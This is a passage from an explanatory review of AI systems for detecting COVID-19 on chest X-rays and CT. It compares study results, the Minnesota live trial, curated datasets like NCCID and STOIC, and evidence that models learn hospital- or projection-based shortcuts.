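| Tabik and colleagues | One hospital, same equipment, PA only | 426 positive, 426 negative images in the dataset | RT-PCR, with severity graded by radiologists | Sensitivity about 73% |
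| Murphy and colleagues | Software and six readers, at a hospital new to the software | 223 positive, 231 negative patients | RT-PCR | AUC 0.81; sensitivity 75% with specificity 78% |
| Wehbe and colleagues | Network and five radiologists, one hospital system | 134 positive, 166 negative images | RT-PCR | AUC 0.88; sensitivity 71%, specificity 92% |

*Artificial Intelligence Applied to Chest X-ray for Differential Diagnosis of COVID-19 Pneumonia* (2021), a smaller study, reported better results. Two centres each supplied patients with COVID-19, patients with other pneumonias and people with negative examinations. The system had a sensitivity of 80% to 98% and a specificity of 88%. The pneumonia controls dated from early 2019 and the COVID-19 patients from early 2020, so differences between the years could have helped the system separate those two groups. A further 820 patients all had COVID-19,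 so they could be used to measure sensitivity but not specificity.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The mix of patients can change the same network's sensitivity by more than the differences between these studies, so the table shouldn't be used to rank the networks from Wehbe's as the best to Dhont's as the worst. Tabik's figures by grade make it possible to calculate the size of this effect.

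| Infected patients in the sample | Sensitivity of the same network |
|---|---|
| Severe only | 98% |
| Moderate and severe, in the Granada proportions | 90% |
| The full Granada sample | 73% |
| Invented sample: 40% normal-looking, 30% mild, 20% moderate, 10% severe | 57% |

Patient selection alone could produce these differences, without any shortcut. The same program could score 90% when the positives come from published cases and 57% when everyone with a positive swab is X-rayed. Dhont's team required only an RT-PCR result, and suggests that mild cases without visible signs partly explain its low scores. Murphy's patients had a mean age of 67 and had gone to an emergency department at the peak of the first Dutch wave, so many were probably quite ill.

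Results also depend on the controls, since other illnesses are harder to tell from COVID-19 than clear lungs are. By the readers' consensus, 117 of Murphy's 454 images were normal and another 120 showed abnormalities that didn't suggest COVID-19. Two studies can also report different sensitivities just because they used different thresholds, as CAD4COVID-XRay's three settings show.

That software later did much worse on a harder task. *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs* (2023) tested it on 3,231 people, of whom 168 had COVID-19. The AUC was 0.60, down from 0.81 in the Netherlands. The X-rays evidently showed little sign of the disease, so a drop this large doesn't necessarily point to shortcuts. A chest radiologist who read 315 of the images flagged only about 30% of the infected patients and 27% of the uninfected ones, which is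 hardly better than guessing. He classed 65% of the infected patients' X-rays as normal. The software may also have worked less well on images from unfamiliar equipment.

Comparing a model with radiologists on the same images can help explain why its score falls in a new hospital. If the radiologists do just as badly, the disease is probably hard to see in those images. If they do well, a shortcut or some other fault in the model becomes more likely. In *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the software had an AUC of 0.68 and the radiologists 0.67, which suggests that the images were hard to read.

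Comparing a model with radiologists is less informative when the model does much better. *A comparison of Covid-19 early detection between convolutional neural networks and radiologists* (2022) used X-rays from patients' first visits and reported an AUC of 0.85 for the model and 0.71 for the consensus of five radiologists. The comparison doesn't show whether the model found faint signs of early disease that people overlook or used something radiologists would ignore, such as which machine took the image.

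### A trial run in twelve hospitals

Most of these tests used stored images, but in November 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota connected a model to the electronic records of 12 hospitals, where it scored new X-rays as they arrived. The study appeared as a preprint, *A Prospective Observational Study* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021), and as a journal article in 2022.

The team trained a DenseNet-121 on images of lungs cut out from the background. The main training set, from the Minnesota hospitals, had 2,220 COVID-19 images from March to June 2020 and 36,288 negatives. All the negatives predated the local epidemic, so the two classes came from the same hospitals but different periods. The team added 9,592 public images, taking the positives from BIMCV and Cohen's collection and the negatives from two older American archives.

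They then tested the model on several sets of images.

| Test images | Source and date of the two classes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections | Different sources; negatives older | Above 0.95 |
| Minnesota hospitals, July 2020 | Same hospitals, same month | 0.80 |
| Indiana University | Same hospital system; positives from 2020, negatives from 2019 | 0.76 |
| Emory University | Same hospital system, March to July 2020 | 0.72 |
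| Minnesota hospitals in live use, January to March 2021 | Same hospitals, same months | 0.70 |

This comparison is useful because the same model was tested on both datasets. It looked nearly perfect on public images where each source supplied only one class, but Sun's team called that performance unrealistic. It was moderately useful at best on patients from the same hospitals. Differences in severity may explain part of the gap, since published cases tend to be clearer, but masking the lungs had not made the public data a fair test.

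The live AUC comes from 5,335 X-rays, 258 (4.8%) of them from patients with COVID-19. Its 95% interval was 0.66 to 0.73, and it showed no significant decline over the study. The task was also harder than in July, because the model scored only patients whose COVID-19 status was unknown or negative at the time. This excluded patients with an earlier positive test, who might have had more visible disease.

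The preprint gives the model's precision in live use as 97%, with a recall of 45%. The precision figure could mislead a hospital, because it is probably the share of negative results that were correct, not the share of positive ones. That share rises with the proportion of uninfected patients, and a program that called everyone negative would already have been right 95% of the time.

Sun and colleagues found that the model did better on patients who needed intensive care than on those who didn't. Its AUC was also higher for Asian patients (0.94) than for white patients (0.65), though the figure for Asian patients is based on only about 19 infected people. The team suggest that members of minority groups may have arrived with more severe disease, which would make their X-rays easier to classify.

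For the journal article, two board-certified radiologists independently read a separate set of 1,638 images. They classified 67.8% and 68.6% of the images correctly, and the model 63.5%, as Applied Radiology reported in *AI Diagnostic Tool Underperforms in Detecting COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs*. The model was less accurate by a statistically significant margin, but the radiologists were also wrong about nearly a third of the images. This fits one explanation from Sun's team, that X-rays alone may not contain enough information to distinguish COVID-19 from other conditions. The team also says the model may have needed better training data.

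A test with an AUC of 0.70 can still be useful. Sun and colleagues compare it with the white blood cell count, which doctors use alongside other signs of appendicitis even though its AUC is only 0.70 to 0.75. The tool's entry in a Radiological Society of North America catalogue, *Chest Radiograph AI Diagnostic Tool for COVID-19 (M Health Fairview)*, recommends using it only to supplement clinical judgement and confirmatory tests, and advises each hospital to set its own threshold because performance varied between sites.

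### Did doctors use the 2020 models on patients?

Little clinical use of these models has been documented. DeGrave told the Allen School in 2021 that it was safe to assume such use was "rare or nonexistent". He thought liability concerns would keep hospitals from using a relatively untested system, but said nobody had complete information on where the models had been deployed. For instance, it was unclear whether the hospitals that had reportedly installed COVID-Net used it on patients. Sun and colleagues wrote the same year that no generalisable model was in daily practice.

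A few systems did reach hospitals, including the CT system that six Chinese hospitals were using by March 2020. In May 2020 Radboudumc, the Dutch university hospital where several of Murphy's co-authors worked, announced that any institution could get CAD4COVID-XRay free on request. The announcement doesn't show how many institutions accepted or whether doctors acted on the scores. In Minnesota the model's scores entered patients' records for research, and the team spent eight weeks explaining the model to staff. The study measured the model's accuracy but not its effect on treatment.

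None of these accounts records harm to a patient, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, because they describe the software's accuracy or availability and not what happened to people who received a wrong result. Harm would also be hard to trace. If a hospital put an infected patient on an ordinary ward because of a false negative, it might never connect the infections that followed with that result.

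## Did curated multi-hospital collections solve the problem?

Curated collections solved part of the problem. From 2020, health services and research groups gathered images of infected and uninfected patients from the same groups of hospitals and linked them to laboratory tests. This removed the perfect match between source and diagnosis that had made many pooled datasets unreliable. But the source could still help a network predict the diagnosis, because some hospitals contributed mostly infected patients and others mostly uninfected ones. In an early version of the British collection, a program given only a patient's region would have had an AUC of about 0.81.

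### The collections

The table compares three of these collections. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* (Cushnan, Bennett and colleagues, 2021) describes the British collection, NCCID. *Study of Thoracic CT in COVID-19* (Revel, Boussouar and colleagues, 2021) describes the French one, STOIC. The figures for BIMCV-COVID19, from the Valencia region of Spain, cover the X-rays that the Dhont and Zhang teams used.

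| | BIMCV-COVID19 | NCCID | STOIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images taken | February to April 2020 | From 2020, plus older images back to January 2017 | March and April 2020 |
| Hospitals | 11 | 19 sites by October 2020, later 26 | 20 |
| Patients | About 6,400 | 7,500 in October 2020, later over 20,000 | 10,735 |
| Both classes from each site? | Both from the same databank | Very uneven between sites | Same entry rule at every hospital |
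| Reference test | Dated RT-PCR | Dated RT-PCR | RT-PCR, repeated for some patients |
| Images | X-ray and CT | Mostly X-ray, some CT, in DICOM format | CT |
| Other data | Test dates | Scanner details; medical history for infected patients | Age, sex, other illnesses, outcome after a month |
| Access | Public | On application, with a withheld test set | 2,000 scans public, the rest on application |

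Dhont's team describe the BIMCV files as PNG and JPG, while Zhang's team report converting them from DICOM, which stores scanner details with the image.

The US Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) publishes images from many institutions through a data portal and withholds some for independent testing. In December 2022, Zhang and colleagues downloaded 6,453 COVID-positive X-rays from 5,199 patients and 20,072 COVID-negative X-rays from 9,947 patients. The Radiological Society of North America organised another international collection, RICORD.

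### What the design fixes

Taking both classes from the same hospitals prevents a network from getting every answer right by recognising the source. It also makes the controls more realistic. NCCID's negatives are people whose hospital tests for COVID-19 all came back negative. STOIC's are people who arrived at an emergency department with breathlessness or low blood oxygen. The network therefore has to separate COVID-19 from the illnesses that doctors confuse with it, rather than from healthy toddlers or patients scanned years earlier.

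Dated RT-PCR results replace the uncertain diagnoses in the early public repositories and let developers check that a patient was infected around the time of the image. NCCID asked for images taken within three weeks of the swab. Half of the infected patients had their first X-ray at least a day before the swab, so staff usually didn't know the result when they chose the machine and projection, though they may well have suspected COVID-19.

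The test still misses infections. In STOIC, 1,041 patients had a negative first test but signs of COVID-19 on CT. Doctors retested 430 of them within a week, and 169 tested positive. If the other 611 had been infected at the same rate, about 240 patients in the negative class would have had COVID-19. The true number is probably lower, because doctors likely retested the patients they suspected most.

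Patient identifiers prevent the leakage that inflated many CT scores. Once NCCID has assigned a patient to its training or test set, all later images of that patient go to the same set. This works only if the identifiers are correct. STOIC's hospitals accidentally exported some scans twice under different anonymous numbers. The team found 235 such scans that two different radiologists had read, and used them to measure how often readers agreed. If nobody had noticed the duplicates, a random split could have put the same scan in both the training and test sets.

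Developers can use scanner records to look for shortcuts before training. Cushnan and colleagues found that NCCID had images of both classes from every manufacturer's scanners, but some manufacturers, including Siemens, had many more images in one class. They also warned that some files store brightness in reverse, so developers must invert them to match the others.

Such records are useful only if staff fill them in. Cushnan and colleagues expected more portable X-rays among infected patients, but staff had labelled only 1.4% of X-rays from positive patients and 0.9% from negative patients as portable. When the team counted every image from a machine that staff had labelled as portable at least once, the shares rose to 14.3% and 16.7%. The team thought even these figures could be underestimates.

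### Training on scans the developers never see

A withheld test set addresses the community-wide overfitting that Roberts and colleagues warned about. Luck alone can raise the top score. If 119 equally good models each had an independent chance error in AUC with a standard deviation of 0.04, the top score would be about 0.10 too high.

The STOIC2021 challenge, which ran from December 2021 to October 2022, was built to avoid this. Boulogne, Lorenz and colleagues (2023), in *The STOIC2021 COVID-19 AI challenge*, describe how the organisers withheld most of the training scans as well as the test scans. The task was to predict from a patient's first CT scan whether someone with COVID-19 would need intubation or die within a month. It had two phases:

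1. Teams trained models on 2,000 public scans and submitted them to the organisers. Thirty teams made 119 submissions to a leaderboard based on 200 hidden patients, with a seven-day wait between attempts. Each team could then submit once to a larger hidden set, which decided who reached the final.
2. The finalists submitted the code for training a model instead of a finished model. The organisers ran it on 9,724 patients' scans, most of which the teams never saw, and tested the result on about 1,000 others.

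Eight of the ten finalist teams submitted code, but only three programs ran at first. The organisers checked the error messages for private information before passing them on, and three more teams then fixed their code without changing their methods. The table shows the AUCs of the six resulting models and the organisers' simple baseline.

| Team | Detecting COVID-19 | Predicting severe COVID-19 (used for the ranking) |
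|---|---|---|
| Code 1055 | 0.616 | 0.815 |
| simon.j | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| Flying Bird | 0.838 | 0.794 |
| hal9000 | 0.829 | 0.788 |
| uaux2 | 0.825 | 0.787 |
| Baseline | 0.818 | 0.775 |
| etro | 0.677 | 0.763 |

The ranking ignored detection, which is why the winner could be so poor at it. The best detection AUC was 0.845, far below the near-perfect results on some pooled CT datasets. That AUC typically corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 77% each, slightly below the 80% that STOIC's radiologists achieved for both.

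For severity, an average of the three best models reached an AUC of 0.783 (95% interval 0.706 to 0.848) on 367 comparable patients, compared with 0.69 for an earlier formula that combined clinical details with radiologists' readings.

All six teams also did better in the final than they had with models trained only on the public scans. More data evidently helped, but the test can't show whether it helped the models recognise disease or the imaging practices of particular hospitals. The organisers drew the hidden patients at random from the same 20 hospitals as the training patients, so this was an internal test. If one hospital treated sicker patients and its scans had a recognisable texture, a model could have used that texture to predict severity in both groups. Boulogne and colleagues acknowledge that they had no external test, because no other public dataset recorded intubation and death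 within a month.

NCCID's withheld set has the same limitation. The health service planned to test software on it before buying, which protects against developers who tune their models to the test. But NCCID divides patients at random, so any link between hospital and diagnosis in the training set will also be in the withheld set. Withholding whole hospitals would be a stricter test. Another option is to calculate the AUC separately within each hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help a model.

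### What the hospital still gives away

Cushnan and colleagues' figures show how strong that link could be. By October 2020, a single site in the East of England had supplied 1,862 negative patients, 43% of the national total, and a single site in the Midlands had supplied 1,511 positive patients, 48% of the national total. The last row of the table below is the totals minus these two regions.

| Region | COVID-positive patients | COVID-negative patients |
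|---|---|---|
| Midlands | 1,638 | 131 |
| East of England | 272 | 1,862 |
| Everywhere else | 1,258 | 2,339 |

A program could rank patients from the Midlands as most likely to have COVID-19, those from the East of England as least likely and everyone else in between. Its AUC would be about 0.81, and if it classified only the Midlands patients as positive, it would be right for 78% of patients. (The calculation includes 1,307 patients whose images hospitals had not yet uploaded, so the figure for the images themselves could differ.)

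The Midlands had a share of national COVID-19 admissions similar to that of London or the north-west, so the imbalance had little to do with where the epidemic was worst. Cushnan and colleagues thought the main reason was how much time hospital imaging staff had to upload cases. Negative cases took much less work to upload, because NCCID asked for only a few details about those patients but required a long clinical form for positive ones.

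Region was also linked to age. The Midlands site was in a city, and the share of people aged 18 to 64 was 18 percentage points higher among the region's infected patients than among its hospital admissions as a whole. A network could therefore have gained some accuracy by estimating age, even if it couldn't recognise the hospital.

The date of an image can also hint at the diagnosis. According to *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability*, a later paper on NCCID's clinical data, the collection had similar numbers of positive and negative patients in the waves of 2020 and 2021, but the number of negatives has since increased. Recent images are therefore more likely to be negative, and a network could use any change in equipment or practice over those years as a shortcut.

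Zhang's team found little difference in sharpness or contrast between the two classes in BIMCV or MIDRC, but a hospital's images can differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to train a network to identify the hospital each image came from, then measure how well its answers predict the diagnosis. Rafferty and Rajan took the first of these steps in 2025, but with four older collections that contain no COVID-19 patients.

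### Ten networks trained on the British data

The best evidence on how NCCID-trained models behave comes from Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*. They trained ten published network designs, including COVID-Net, on 20,515 NCCID X-rays. They left out all images from the Leeds area to use a Leeds hospital trust as an external test. A second external test used the Granada images that Tabik's team had collected. The table gives the AUCs of four of the ten designs.

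| Network | NCCID, held-out images | Leeds | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| XViTCOS | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| COVID-Net | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Residual attention network | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

COVID-Net was 66% accurate on the held-out NCCID images, compared with the 93.3% its developers had reported on COVIDx. The original task had three classes and this one had two, but the gap is far too large for that difference to explain.

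Nine of the ten networks did at least as well in Leeds as on the held-out NCCID images, and the tenth lost 0.02 of AUC. Models trained on pooled data had collapsed, so this result suggests that these networks didn't rely heavily on recognising individual hospitals. Their internal scores were also below the 0.81 that could be achieved from region alone in 2020. Either the regional imbalance had shrunk as the collection grew, or the networks made little use of it.

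One reason may be that Harkness and colleagues counted every X-ray from before 2019 as negative, and NCCID had asked hospitals for older images of patients who later caught COVID-19. Hospitals that supplied mainly infected patients would therefore have supplied negatives too, often from the same people. The drawback is that fewer of the patients may have been ill enough to need a bedside X-ray when those older images were taken.

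Precision fell in Leeds, from 53% to 34% for Xception, but this is weak evidence of failure because precision drops when a disease is rarer. Only 16% of the Leeds images were positive, compared with 33% of the NCCID test images. Xception flagged a smaller share of uninfected patients' images in Leeds, about 23% compared with 29% in the NCCID test set.

A model could do well in Leeds by using a shortcut that British hospitals share. In the NCCID training images, 83% of the positives but only 65% of the negatives were AP. Classifying by projection alone would give an AUC of 0.59, and Xception produced more false positives on AP images than on PA ones. Harkness and colleagues also found that its saliency maps often highlighted tubes, monitor wires, printed annotations and the edges of the heart, which look different in the two projections.

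The Granada test removes the projection cue because all its images are PA. Xception's AUC fell only moderately, but at the usual threshold it detected just 30% of the infected patients and flagged about 5% of the uninfected ones. A network that had learned to treat PA images as a sign of health would also classify most patients as negative.

Other explanations are possible. Harkness and colleagues counted an X-ray as positive if the patient had a positive test up to 14 days before it or 28 days after it, while the Granada team allowed only 24 hours. Nearly a fifth of the infected patients in Granada had normal-looking X-rays, and Xception missed 99% of those. It also missed about 94% of the mild cases and a third of the severe ones, though faint signs of disease are less likely to explain the severe cases it missed. Tabik's own system, trained on the Granada images, recognised 98% of the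 severe cases.

Cropping the images to a rectangle around the lungs didn't help. With cropped images, Xception performed slightly worse in Leeds and slightly better in Granada than it did with uncropped ones, and it produced more false positives on anteroposterior (AP) images.

### Too late for diagnosis

Most of these collections came too late to help diagnose patients when tests were scarce. BIMCV was the exception, with COVID-19 images available in 2020, but DeGrave's team found that a model trained on those images and on negatives from another Valencian collection still failed elsewhere. Dhont's team later took both positive and negative images from BIMCV and got more modest but steadier results.

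STOIC's hospitals saw the study's last patient in April 2020, but the organisers didn't release the 2,000 public scans until December 2021. NCCID began in 2020, but in October of that year, two months before vaccination began in the UK, its hospitals were apparently still uploading data from first-wave patients. At the peak, hospitals in England and Wales admitted about 20,000 people a week with COVID-19, while fewer than 400 a week were added to the database.

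The STOIC2021 organisers gave no credit for detecting COVID-19 because RT-PCR could already do it. Predicting who would become severely ill was still useful, and it requires a collection that includes patients' outcomes as well as their test results.

Researchers have since used the collections mainly to study the disease and to test methods. *Delineating COVID-19 subgroups using routine clinical data identifies distinct in-hospital outcomes* used NCCID records from 14 NHS trusts to look for groups of patients who fared differently in hospital. Harkness's team used the images to re-examine published detection models, and Zhang's team used BIMCV and MIDRC to look for shortcuts. The STOIC2021 organisers published the code of all six successful entries, so other hospitals can retrain the models on their own scans. Boulogne and colleagues suggest the code may also work for other diseases, since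 most of the methods aren't specific to COVID-19.

Cushnan and colleagues hoped that NCCID would serve as a blueprint for future national imaging databases. In a new epidemic, an existing network for collecting images could save months. It would need to make images from negative patients as easy to submit as those from positive patients, or busy hospitals could recreate the same imbalance. In 2025, Rafferty and Rajan called collections that span countries the most powerful way to reduce bias in chest X-ray data, but thought they were still infeasible.
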